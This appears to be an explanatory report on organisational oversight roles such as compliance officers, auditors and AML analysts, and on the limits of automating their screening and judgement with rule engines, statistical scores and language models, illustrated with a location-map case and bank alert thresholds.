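# Human oversight roles in organisations and the limits of automating them

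## What oversight roles do and how far tools can take them over

An oversight function is a role or unit that checks whether an organisation acts lawfully, safely and within its own rules. Banks, hospitals, software companies and government departments usually have several. Much of the work is reading contracts, payment records, design documents and complaints. Software has sorted some of this material for decades. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can summarise or write documents, have since made it possible to automate far more of this work. How much of the job they can take over depends on the part of the job and on which decisions the organisation lets the software make.

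### The roles

A compliance officer checks that a company follows the law and its own code of conduct. When a sales team wants to pay an agent abroad to help win a contract, the compliance officer finds out who the agent is and whether the fee could be a bribe. An internal auditor, also an employee, tests whether the company's procedures work in practice, for instance by sampling sixty supplier payments and checking whether each has an approved invoice. An external auditor works for an outside accounting firm and gives an opinion on the published accounts. The external auditor routinely asks the company's bank directly how much money the company holds there.

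Some oversight roles exist because a law requires them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who might advise a hospital on the risks to patients before it shares their records with a research company. The money-laundering reporting officer at a British bank receives colleagues' suspicions about customers and decides which ones to report to the National Crime Agency. Inspectors general investigate US federal agencies from within and report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. An inspector general might check whether disaster relief went to people who never lived in the disaster area.

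Technology companies also employ product risk reviewers, who examine a planned feature before release and ask for changes if it could harm users or break the law. Meta cut privacy compliance staff in October 2025, citing a shift to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025).

### The three lines and independence

The usual account of how these roles fit together is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The institute introduced it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and later dropped "defense" because companies also have to take risks to succeed. The current version dates from 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*.

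In this model, the business units are the first line. They run the operations and own the risks that come with them. Compliance and risk staff form the second line, which offers expertise, monitors the business units and challenges them. Internal audit, the third line, checks both and reports to the board. All three work at the same time, so a problem does not have to pass through them in order. External auditors are outside the three lines and give the board and regulators additional assurance.

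Independence matters because a reviewer whose promotion depends on the head of product has a reason to find the product acceptable. In its earlier position paper on the model, the IIA concluded that compliance and risk staff are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, because their advice forms part of how management decides. Internal audit is independent because the board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and its funding, and meets the chief auditor without managers in the room. Auditors also take no management decisions and decline to vouch for any activity they run or recently ran. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that the 2026 statement keeps this core structure. Some laws add protections, such as the GDPR's ban on dismissing data protection officers for doing their job.

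The boundary between the business and its checkers is less clear than the diagram shows. The governance commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, objects that the new definition of the second line is so broad that it includes much of the finance department and the information security team. He would have limited it to people who provide assurance and report to management. His objection has some force for product risk reviewers, because a reviewer who helps a team redesign a feature and then approves the redesign is partly checking their own work.

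Software can further blur the separation between the three lines. If the product team sets the thresholds in the tool that checks its features, the check is the product team's own, even if another department issues the report. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) lists, among the benefits of AI, dashboards that combine findings from all three lines and automated assessment of the evidence behind them. Sharing these tools would reduce duplicated effort, but an error in the common system would reach all three lines at once.

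### One feature, five tasks

Checking even one decision involves several kinds of work, and an invented case shows how they differ. A social media company plans a map that shows users where other people are at any moment. Several million of its users are between 13 and 17. The product team wants to release the map in three weeks, with location sharing switched on for everyone.

Somebody first has to find the problem. The product manager has truthfully answered no to the question on the company's release form about whether the feature collects new personal data, since the app already collects location to show the local weather. But the feature will show that location to other users for the first time. A risk reviewer notices this only because she reads the design document attached to the form, where a line near the end lists the default audience as friends and friends of friends.

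Then she has to judge how much it matters. A stranger who persuades one 15-year-old to accept a friend request could track that teenager's whole circle of friends from school to home. Few users would do this, but the harm could be grave and the company could not undo it. The map would also make it easier for a great many teenagers to find each other and meet up. The reviewer has to weigh a rare, severe harm against a common, small benefit, and the design document doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

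Applying the law is a separate task. The GDPR requires an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned, before any use of personal data that is likely to put them at high risk. Under Britain's code of practice on children's data, online services should keep location settings off by default for under-18s unless they can show a compelling reason not to. The main US federal statute on children's online privacy covers only children under 13. The reviewer, or a lawyer, must establish which of these rules apply to the company and whether "the map works better with more people on it" is a compelling reason.

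After that, a person decides and answers for the decision. For example, the chief privacy officer might allow the map on condition that sharing is off by default for teenagers and reaches only the friends they pick. Her name goes on the record. If a child comes to harm, a regulator, a court or the child's parents can ask her why she thought those conditions were enough. Being answerable means that she has to give reasons and can lose her job over them.

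Finally, someone has to be able to stop the release. If the product team ships the map with the old defaults, the reviewer needs the power to pull it, or a way to escalate the matter past the head of product to the chief executive or the board without wrecking her career. Months later, internal auditors check a sample of released features to see whether each one was reviewed and whether the product team kept to the conditions, but they do not rule on the map itself.

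### Three kinds of tool

A rule engine applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as "if a feature collects new personal data, hold the release for review". It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can look up why. But it uses only the facts people enter, so the product manager's honest "no" would have let the map through without review.

A statistical score is a number that a program computes from past cases. A program trained on several thousand old reviews might give the map 0.8 out of 1 because earlier features involving location and young users often had problems. The score is a reason to look at the map more closely, but doesn't by itself prove that anything is wrong. Staff choose the threshold above which they open a case. A lower threshold reduces misses, where the tool passes a case that has a problem, but increases false alarms, where it flags a case that has none.

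A language model takes text as input, so it can process the design document itself, pick out the default audience and write a paragraph on why it matters, even if nobody at the company was thinking of location maps when they set the model up. It can also write a fluent but false statement or leave out the one line that mattered. According to Bloomberg Government, staff in privacy work have to configure older tools rule by rule, while newer products start from a trained model and a prompt. Some vendors now sell language models as agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, such as opening files, comparing them with a policy and filing a report.

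### Degrees of delegation

Any of these tools can play a small or large part in a decision. The table shows the range for the location map.

| Degree | What the tool does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Writes a first version of the impact assessment | Checks it against the design, rewrites it and forms a view |
| Sorts | Places the map in a queue of 400 features, riskiest first | Reviews the features in that order, as far as time allows |
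| Recommends | Proposes release with sharing off for under-18s, and gives grounds | Makes the decision, with the proposal as one input |
| Decides subject to sign-off | Completes the decision, which takes effect on approval | Approves it, or overrides it by choosing something else |
| Decides alone | Releases or blocks the map | Nothing in this case, though someone may inspect a sample later |

Delegation means letting a tool's output settle a case that a person used to settle. Formally, this happens only in the bottom row, but in practice it can begin much higher up. Suppose a tool only sorts the 400 features for review. If the reviewers get through 150 before the release date and the rest go out anyway, the tool has in effect approved 250 features that nobody opened.

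How far a tool takes over a role also depends on how people use it, whatever the product's label. Bloomberg Government describes software from the privacy management company DataGrail that generates an impact assessment for a person to approve. The software only drafts the assessment if the approver checks it against the design, but it makes the decision, subject to sign-off, if the approver just glances at it and clicks. DataGrail's chief executive, Daniel Barber, told Bloomberg Government that people must still oversee how decisions are made, especially legal ones. Ben Brook, who runs the competing firm Transcend, went further, saying that a well-built system can match or outperform humans in privacy reviews. Both men sell such systems, and the article gives no test results to support Brook's claim.

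Thorough checking also reduces the savings from these tools. *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (Hu, Yao and Lu, 2025) reports interviews with 24 professionals in law, healthcare, finance and other fields about their use of language models. The interviewees treated every output as an unverified draft, and one analyst complained that the tool was "just adding to my 'auditing' workload". Recruitment ran from July to September 2024, so the complaint concerns much weaker models than those of 2026. Output from better models should need fewer corrections, but a person who has to vouch for a document still has to read it.

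A company can also choose a different degree of automation for each task. It might let a tool search all its design documents for location features and draft the legal analysis, but leave the decision and the power to stop a release entirely with people.

### How widely oversight teams use such tools

The *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026), by the trade publication Compliance Week and the compliance software company konaAI, covers 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit. Slightly more than half worked for companies with fewer than 5,000 employees, and about 30% worked in financial services. Of the respondents, 83% said their organisation used AI. Compliance teams were further behind, with about 30% not yet using it for their own work, roughly half having started within the past year, and only 5% having more than two years' experience. Nearly 40% of the companies had deployed AI for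 risk assessment and monitoring. While 42% of respondents trusted AI's outputs, 48% were neutral. The 83% figure is best treated as a high estimate, because konaAI benefits if adoption looks widespread and people who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than those who ignore it.

The consultancy KPMG (2026) surveyed 725 chief ethics and compliance officers and likewise found that risk assessment and management was the most common use, at 50%.

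Internal auditors report more use, though much of it is casual. In a webinar poll of 161 chief audit executives in May 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) found that 93% of audit functions used AI in some way, but only 15% had defined, organised uses for it. About half of the executives said individuals tried out tools as they saw fit. In a separate Gartner (2026) poll of 743 audit professionals, 60% used generative AI to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, 35% for risk assessment and planning, 30% for audit testing, and 12% for reviews of the audit department's own quality. Most of these uses fall in the top rows of the table. Neither poll measured how often a tool's output settles a case without a person.

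Estimates of AI use in finance differ widely because the surveys covered different groups and used different questions. Wolters Kluwer's *Q1 2026 banking compliance AI trend report* (2026) covers 148 financial institutions, of which 31.8% had AI in regular operation and another 29.1% were piloting it. SEON, which sells fraud prevention software, surveyed 1,010 fraud, risk and compliance leaders and put the figure at 98%, as Corporate Compliance Insights' *News Roundup March 6 2026* (2026) reports. Fraud teams screen huge numbers of similar transactions, which suits statistical scoring, so a higher figure is plausible there even apart from SEON's commercial interest in reporting one. The share of compliance professionals using or trialling AI rose from 30% in 2023 to 53% in 2025, according to a study by the ratings and data company Moody's that UK Finance's *AI adoption rises in compliance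 measurement still lags* (2025) summarises.

Staffing trends are mixed so far. In SEON's survey, 94% of organisations planned to add at least one full-time employee in 2026. Among 373 internal audit leaders in North America, however, 18% said their staff shrank in 2025, up from 11% the year before and close to the 19% of 2009, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*. Budgets fall for many reasons, so the figure alone does not show that AI caused these cuts.

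### Automating the overseers and overseeing AI

In automated oversight, a machine helps to check an organisation's conduct. That conduct may be a bribe, a false invoice or a map with the wrong default setting, and it may involve no AI at all. Automated oversight is easy to confuse with human oversight of AI, which is a separate research field. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when they see reason to, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on a patient.

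When an organisation runs AI, its oversight roles extend to the AI. Gaube and colleagues put compliance officers in a separate layer of their oversight scheme, alongside the people who correct single outputs and the developers who watch for faults that build up over time. In their example, a hospital compliance officer orders the retraining of a model in response to patient reports. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies the auditors' Three Lines Model to AI risks, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for internal audit at the companies that build the most capable models.

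When a compliance department adopts an AI tool to check the location map, the tool can fail in its own ways, so the reviewer who used to check the product team has to check the tool as well.

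## Finding the cases that need attention

The reviewer in the location-map case found the problem by reading one design document to the end. Nobody can check the millions of payments a large bank handles that closely, so people review only the payments that software flags. Auditors now screen company accounts in a similar way. Screening saves a lot of reading, but it leaves most cases to the software, because no person looks at the cases it passes.

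### How a bank screens payments

Money laundering means passing off the proceeds of crime as lawful income. US banks must generally report cash deposits of more than $10,000. They must also file a suspicious activity report when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Some criminals split their cash into smaller deposits to stay under the $10,000 limit. Suppose a café owner pays in $9,500 on each of four consecutive days.

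The bank's monitoring system computes a score from the four deposits, the account's history and what the owner told the bank about her business. A rule engine might add points for repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, while a statistical program might compare her takings with those of other cafés. If the bank has set the threshold at 0.6 out of 1, her score of 0.7 triggers an alert. With a score of 0.5, the deposits would have gone through without anyone looking at them.

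*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes how an analyst who opens an alert must quickly decide whether the activity has an innocent explanation, needs a deeper investigation or should be reported. A street festival outside the café that week, for example, might explain the activity. If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that gives law enforcement access to the reports. The bank then keeps monitoring the account.

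FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, treats the stages as interdependent because a fault at any one can spoil the rest. Under the manual, examiners ask whether the criteria for raising alerts are reasonable, whether someone independent has validated the program, and who can change its assumptions.

The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, roughly one for every 25 alerts. Their anti-money-laundering work employed more than 14,000 people and cost about $2.4 billion. Among the banks that kept count, a median of 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That figure understates how useful the reports are, since investigators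 can search them without contacting the bank. More than 72% of the federal law enforcement staff GAO surveyed used such reports in their work.

### The case for letting software search

Software can screen many records that nobody checked before. If 40 of 50,000 supplier payments lack an approved invoice, an internal auditor who samples 60 payments at random has about a 5% chance of picking even one of the 40. A program that compares every payment with the invoice file could find all 40 in minutes if the records are accurate, and could repeat the search every night.

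External auditors can do the same with journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's books. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reviewed the tools of the country's six largest audit firms. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) describes machine learning that analyses every journal entry or revenue transaction and picks out the unusual ones. If a finance director adds a round £3 million to revenue late on the last night of the year, an auditor who samples sixty of the company's two million entries will probably miss it. A program that checks all of them has a good chance of flagging it.

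Checking every entry still misses whatever the company never recorded, such as a hidden loan. It can also miss a forged invoice that matches a forged payment record. External auditors therefore ask the bank for the company's balance and go to the warehouse to count the stock. Software can speed up some of this work too. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) cites research in which drones and counting software cut the time for a stock count from 681 hours to 19.

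The savings matter because human review is slow. Banks told the Bank Policy Institute in 2024 that one suspicious activity report took them 21.41 hours on average, ten times the official estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. The banks were arguing for a lighter burden, but their figure included the work of reviewing alerts and building a case, which the official estimate left out. Joanna Frendo, chief risk and compliance officer at the online broker Deriv, argues in *AML in the age of AI* that AI can process volumes no human team could match, but adds that high volumes often make the human review cursory.

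### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit. Its tool flags 90% of the illicit transactions and 2% of the lawful ones, producing 900 correct alerts and 19,980 false alarms. Only 4.3% of the 20,880 alerts are correct, even though the tool is right about 98% of the lawful transactions. Lawful transactions are so common that even 2% of them far outnumber all the illicit ones.

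The bank then tries a stricter threshold, at which the tool catches 70% of the illicit transactions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit transactions caught | 900 | 700 |
| Illicit transactions missed | 100 | 300 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 4,995 |
| Total alerts | 20,880 | 5,695 |
| Share of alerts that are sound | 4.3% | 12.3% |

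The stricter threshold cuts alerts by 73% but triples the number of illicit transactions missed. If each alert takes half an hour to review, the bank saves about 7,600 hours. If it keeps the original threshold, it gets about 75 extra false alarms for each extra illicit transaction it catches.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the crime and on what happens to the customers. Seventy-five short file checks are worthwhile if they find one payment to a human trafficker, but hard to justify if they find one small tax dodge, especially if the bank freezes each customer's account during the check and some of them can't pay their rent. False alarms burden customers and analysts, while misses mainly harm the victims of the crime. The error rates don't determine how much harm to one group is acceptable to prevent harm to the other. Whoever sets the threshold makes that policy decision,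 even if the bank treats it as a technical setting and leaves it to the software supplier.

Banks also have their own interests in where the line goes. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, a statement to the US Senate's banking committee on behalf of large banks, Baer complained that examiners grade banks on things they can count, such as alerts and reports, and don't consider whether the reports helped to catch anyone. Banks graded this way have good reason to tolerate false alarms. Regulators have since proposed to change the incentive. Under a Federal Reserve proposal of July 2026, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and leave isolated or technical ones aside, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). AI could have the opposite effect by making reports cheaper to produce. Thomson Reuters warns that banks already inclined to file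 rather than risk a miss will use AI agents to file even more, leaving law enforcement with more noise to sort through.

Legislators face the same choice when they write a threshold into law. US banks would have filed 65% fewer cash reports and 21% fewer suspicious activity reports in 2018 if the dollar thresholds for both had been twice as high, according to FinCEN figures that GAO published. The police feared losing useful intelligence if the thresholds rose.

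### Whether better tools ease the trade-off

Unlike a stricter threshold, a better tool can in principle reduce both false alarms and misses, as suppliers often promise. The percentages they quote need careful reading. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) cites a machine-learning system with false positives below 3%, compared with more than 95% for rule-based systems. The first figure could be the share of lawful transactions that are wrongly flagged, and the second the share of alerts that are false. In the worked example, the tool with the original threshold wrongly flags only 2% of lawful transactions, yet 96% of its alerts are false.

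Tests that report both false alarms and missed cases show smaller gains. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarises a 2020 study in which a model at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of suspicious cases. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports a worse trade-off on synthetic data. Adding a second model reduced the alerts from 72 to 65, but it also reduced the illicit transactions caught from 64 to 59, so five of the seven alerts it removed were correct.

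Language models can now also do the analyst's first review of an alert. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested three of them on sanctions screening, in which a bank checks its customers against official lists of people it must not serve. The test used 12,200 fictitious customers, 1,200 of them based on people on the UK and EU lists. A name search raised the alerts, and each model used a written policy to decide whether to clear an alert or pass it on to an investigator. A simple rule that compared dates of birth passed on 298 innocent customers. The best model passed on seven, because it could recognise that similar surnames were different names.

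The models also cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert. When Huyut excluded 21 test customers with faulty dates of birth, the simple rule missed nobody, while every model still missed some listed people. Before that correction, the models had looked no worse than the rule. Clearing even one listed person breaches sanctions law, so Huyut recommends using the models only behind a fixed date check and sending every doubtful name to a person.

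Complex investigations are harder to automate. Bretton AI, which sells AI services to banks, tested 14 leading models on 79 money-laundering alerts. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports that the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the investigations. To pass, a model had to both decide correctly whether to escalate the case and leave an accurate record that the bank could defend. Across all models, 65% of decisions matched those of human analysts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for the record. In cases with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was 13%. Eight of the models escalated innocent cases less often than they failed to escalate cases that needed it, which is the worse error for a bank that fears missed cases above all.

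A tool can also raise very few false alarms simply because it looks at very little. *AMLBench* (2026) had four language models trace funds in a case involving the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, in a limited number of steps. At least 95% of the addresses each model submitted were relevant to the case, but the model that searched most widely came across only 2.19% of the relevant transfers. An investigator could therefore conclude almost nothing from what the models left out.

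Buying more AI has not yet made alerts easier to handle at many banks. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* that more than 90% of banks in a survey commissioned by the surveillance company Shield still worked with large volumes of alerts, and that false alarms were as much of a problem as in 2024.

### AI and the quality of audits

Restatements, which are corrections to accounts that an auditor has approved, give researchers a measure of success in auditing that they lack for bank screening. Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and Fedyk counted restatements by the clients of 36 large US audit firms and used more than 310,000 employee profiles from 2010 to 2019 to find out how many AI specialists each firm employed. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's share of AI specialists over three years was associated with a 5% reduction in the likelihood of a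 restatement. It was also associated with 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1% fewer after four, with the losses concentrated among junior staff.

Law and Shen dispute the job losses. They compared 648 audit offices before and after each hired its first AI specialist, with offices that had none as the control group. They found 4.3% more auditor jobs at offices that had hired one. They point out that the earlier study measured slower job growth, which can happen while the total number of jobs is rising. The earlier study's result also seems to depend on which controls for firm size the analysis includes. None of the 11 audit partners Law and Shen interviewed believed that AI had replaced auditors or would.

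The two studies largely agree on audit quality. Law and Shen found that offices with AI staff gave more accurate opinions on whether clients could stay in business and whether their internal controls worked, and that their clients had fewer serious restatements. Offices that hire AI specialists may also be better run in other ways, though the results held when Law and Shen used the local supply of AI talent to isolate the effect of hiring. The data in both studies end in 2019, before audit firms had modern language models. The studies support giving auditors better statistical tools, but neither tests what happens when a tool replaces the auditor's judgement.

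The audit firms could have supplied more recent evidence, but the FRC's 2025 review found that none of the six largest formally measured how their automated tools affected audit quality. Firms that monitored the tools mostly counted how many teams used them, typically to manage software licences. The firms gave these answers in spring 2024 and said they intended to do more. Until they measure the effect on quality, they can't tell whether a tool improves their audits or only adds work.

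Language models have introduced new sources of error. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that a model may leave out important information, and that auditors may misuse even a correct output. For example, a tool might search a contract for leases and summarise only the passages about them. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract could overlook a penalty clause elsewhere in it.

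### How screening fails

Screening works best on problems somebody has anticipated. The release form for the location map, for instance, had no question about new audiences. In banking, fixed rules tend to miss laundering that runs through several companies, because each company's payments look ordinary. A statistical program can pick up some unusual patterns without a specific rule, but only in the data it receives. Crowe's *Lessons From Recent BSA/AML Enforcement Actions* advises banks to compare the volume of data they send to a monitoring model with the volume that arrives, since missing records raise no alerts.

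A difference in spelling can keep a case from reaching an investigator. In Huyut's test, the initial name search found every listed person under an exact name but missed 31% of those whose Arabic names appeared in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A second search method reduced the share missed to 26%. The missed names never reached the language models or an investigator, so improving those later stages would not have caught them.

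Proxies cause a different kind of error. A bank can't observe criminal intent, so its model relies on features that often accompany crime, such as heavy use of cash or transfers to certain countries. A market trader who sends money to her parents abroad may have both. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) points out that such behavioural features may explain part of the difference in how a model treats different groups, and that banks regard them as legitimate signs of risk. Although these features may predict crime on average, innocent people who share them bear most of the false alarms, a problem that also arises in benefit-fraud screening. Removing nationality from the data helps little if transfers abroad reveal much the same thing.

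Past investigations can also distort the search. Banks usually train their models on earlier cases that staff marked as suspicious, and staff could mark only those they had looked at. If two branches have 50 money launderers each, and the bank has investigated 40% of customers at the first and 10% at the second, it will have found about 20 launderers at the first and 5 at the second. A model trained on those results will rate the first branch as four times as risky and send more investigators there. They will find more launderers, and the next version of the model will appear to confirm the pattern.

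Banks get little information that could correct such a pattern. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* explains that they don't learn how useful their reports have been to law enforcement. US rules don't require them to document a decision not to report, according to JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*, so there may be no record of why a case was wrongly cleared. The government's own records are also incomplete, and GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) called for better Justice Department statistics on how investigators use the reports.

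A bank can look for illicit transactions that its tool missed by having people review cases the tool passed. The software company Abrigo recommends testing samples from just above and just below the threshold, which shows whether the threshold is roughly right. These samples won't reveal a kind of crime that the tool scores near zero. For that, the bank needs a random sample of everything the tool passed, which takes a lot of work to review. At the original threshold in the worked example, 100 illicit transactions remain among the 979,120 that raised no alert, so analysts would have to review nearly 10,000 transactions, on average, to find one.

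## Judgement in cases the rules do not settle

After screening flags a case, someone has to decide how to handle it. Often this takes little thought. If a supplier payment has no approved invoice, the auditor reports it. In the location-map case, though, the reviewer had to use her judgement about how bad it was to show teenagers' whereabouts to friends of friends, and whether a default setting was reason enough to delay a release, because no policy settled either question.

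"Judgement" is a vague word, and professionals sometimes use it to defend work they would rather not have measured. In this case, the reviewer noticed that the map was unlike the features the release form was written to cover, asked what could go wrong, and weighed the harm against the benefit, although the two have no common scale. Noticing matters most because the other steps depend on it. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) treats the ability to recognise when a situation calls for reflection or restraint as central to human oversight, but provides no data on who has this ability.

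Sometimes a reviewer also has to make an exception. Suppose the company later bans all location sharing by under-18s, and a team then proposes a feature that sends parents their child's location if the child has an epileptic seizure. The ban covers this feature, but nobody who voted for the ban wanted to block a feature like this. A reviewer with discretion, meaning authority to choose between permitted outcomes or depart from a rule, can approve it.

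### Why rules leave gaps

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why better drafting doesn't remove such cases. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park. Cars and buses plainly count, but a child's electric toy car might or might not. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words "open texture". It arises partly because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and partly because, not having thought of the toy car, they never decided how much quiet to give up for children's fun. Whoever applies the rule has to make that decision, because studying the meaning of "vehicle" more closely won't settle it.

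Organisations also leave questions open to save effort. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard economist and lawyer, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ in when somebody works out their content. This happens in advance for a rule, such as "no payments over 10,000 euros without a second signature", and when a case comes up for a standard, such as "take reasonable care". Suppose a company would need 40 hours to agree a rule on location features. Each review would then take ten minutes, compared with two hours under a general standard. The rule would save time overall only if the company reviewed at least 22 features, so a company that expects three in the next few years does better with the standard.

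Kaplow added that a rule doesn't have to be crude, because it can include any number of conditions. Language models can draft such a detailed rule in minutes. They can also apply a vague standard to a design document in seconds, so it isn't obvious whether they help more with rules or with standards. Neither use shortens the part of the 40 hours that the managers spend arguing about what the rule should be.

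### Who holds the discretion

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make public policy through their daily decisions. Their cases vary too much for instructions to cover, and they have too little time for each. They cope by using routines and shortcuts, some of which serve the staff better than the public. For example, a caseworker with 200 files may start with the people who are easiest to help. Lipsky thought this discretion was unavoidable, but he didn't assume that officials used it well.

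When software decides cases, discretion moves from the officials who handled them to the people who design the system, including lawyers and programmers. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, 2002) describes this change in the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials there first dealt with individual files and later filled in screens that guided the decision. Eventually computers settled most cases without them. A programmer who has to turn "lives away from home" into a box on a form also decides what happens to a student who spends half the week with her parents.

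The designer's choice applies to every student in the same way and an auditor can inspect it, but the designer has to make it before meeting any of the students. A caseworker's mistake harms fewer people than a designer's, and a colleague might decide the next case differently.

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, gives individual justice as a reason to keep people involved in deciding individual cases. Individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A statistical score can't do this, because it rates a person by what happened to others with similar records. More data makes that comparison group smaller, but the score still depends on it.

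The legal theorist Frederick Schauer had already challenged this ideal in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that people generalise too. A compliance officer who distrusts an agent with an address in a tax haven is generalising from earlier agents. Schauer seems right, but a person can ask the agent for an explanation and give weight to an answer that fits no existing category, which a fixed score can't do. Individual justice also conflicts with consistency, as Binns recognises, since two officers who each assess a case afresh may well reach different answers.

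### The record of expert prediction

Psychologists have tested expert judgement against simple formulas since the mid-twentieth century, and the experts have rarely done better. In a 1954 book, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies and found that statistical methods consistently predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than skilled people did. Other clinicians reacted with "hostility and disbelief", according to Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*.

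In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) counted 136 studies and found the formula almost always as good as the expert or better. In the meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled the results of many studies and put the formula's average advantage at about 10%. By one of their counts, 63 studies favoured the formula, 65 were roughly level and 8 favoured the expert. The experts' training and experience made no measurable difference. Experts who had interviewed the person concerned fell further behind the formula, which counts against the belief that meeting people reveals what the file leaves out.

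On average, formulas have a small advantage over human judgement. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey of psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that put it at 0.12 of a standard deviation. But even when the two are equally accurate, the formula is preferable because it costs almost nothing to run.

Test conditions also affect how people compare with algorithms. Dressel and Farid had found that members of the public predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants got no feedback after each answer. Oversight staff usually work without such feedback. A bank's analysts, for example, seldom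 find out whether their reports helped the police.

Inconsistency explains part of the experts' poor record. A tired expert may give different answers to the same facts, which a formula never does. Researchers have tested how much this matters by fitting a formula to an expert's past judgements and using it in the expert's place. The formula has no extra information, but it always weighs the facts the way the expert usually does. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* collects such comparisons and shows that consistency doesn't always help. In some of its medical studies the formula did better than the psychologists it was modelled on, but it did worse than clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests.

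Experts also disagree with each other. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the term "noise" for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. They asked underwriters at an insurance company to price identical risks. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. If two quotes averaged $10,000, one would be $7,250 and the other $12,750. These errors don't cancel out, because the company loses the customer it overcharges and loses money on the one it undercharges.

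Noise is just as hard to defend in oversight. The café owner's account shouldn't depend on which analyst opened the alert, and product teams soon learn which reviewer is lenient. An algorithm removes this variation but may introduce an error that affects everyone. Kahneman and his co-authors also recommend remedies that keep people in charge, such as having several people judge a case separately and averaging their answers.

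This research is strongest on predictions that people can later check, such as whether a parolee reoffended, but nobody can check in the same way how much privacy a teenager should give up for convenience. Formulas also depend on people to choose their inputs. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that several scholars therefore propose having people pick the relevant factors and a model combine them. A privacy team could, for example, have reviewers decide which features of a design matter and a program score every design on them.

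### What happens when judges overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions allow a direct test of human judgement against a tool. A US judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and by law must base that decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulation in which an algorithm's choices cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42% with no increase in crime. The judges' main error appeared to be treating irrelevant details as informative.

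Unlike that simulation, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could see an algorithm's recommendations. Its data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of previous convictions. It recommended jail for about 16% of defendants, those with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases overall. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended jailing and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing, often by setting bail that the defendant didn't pay.

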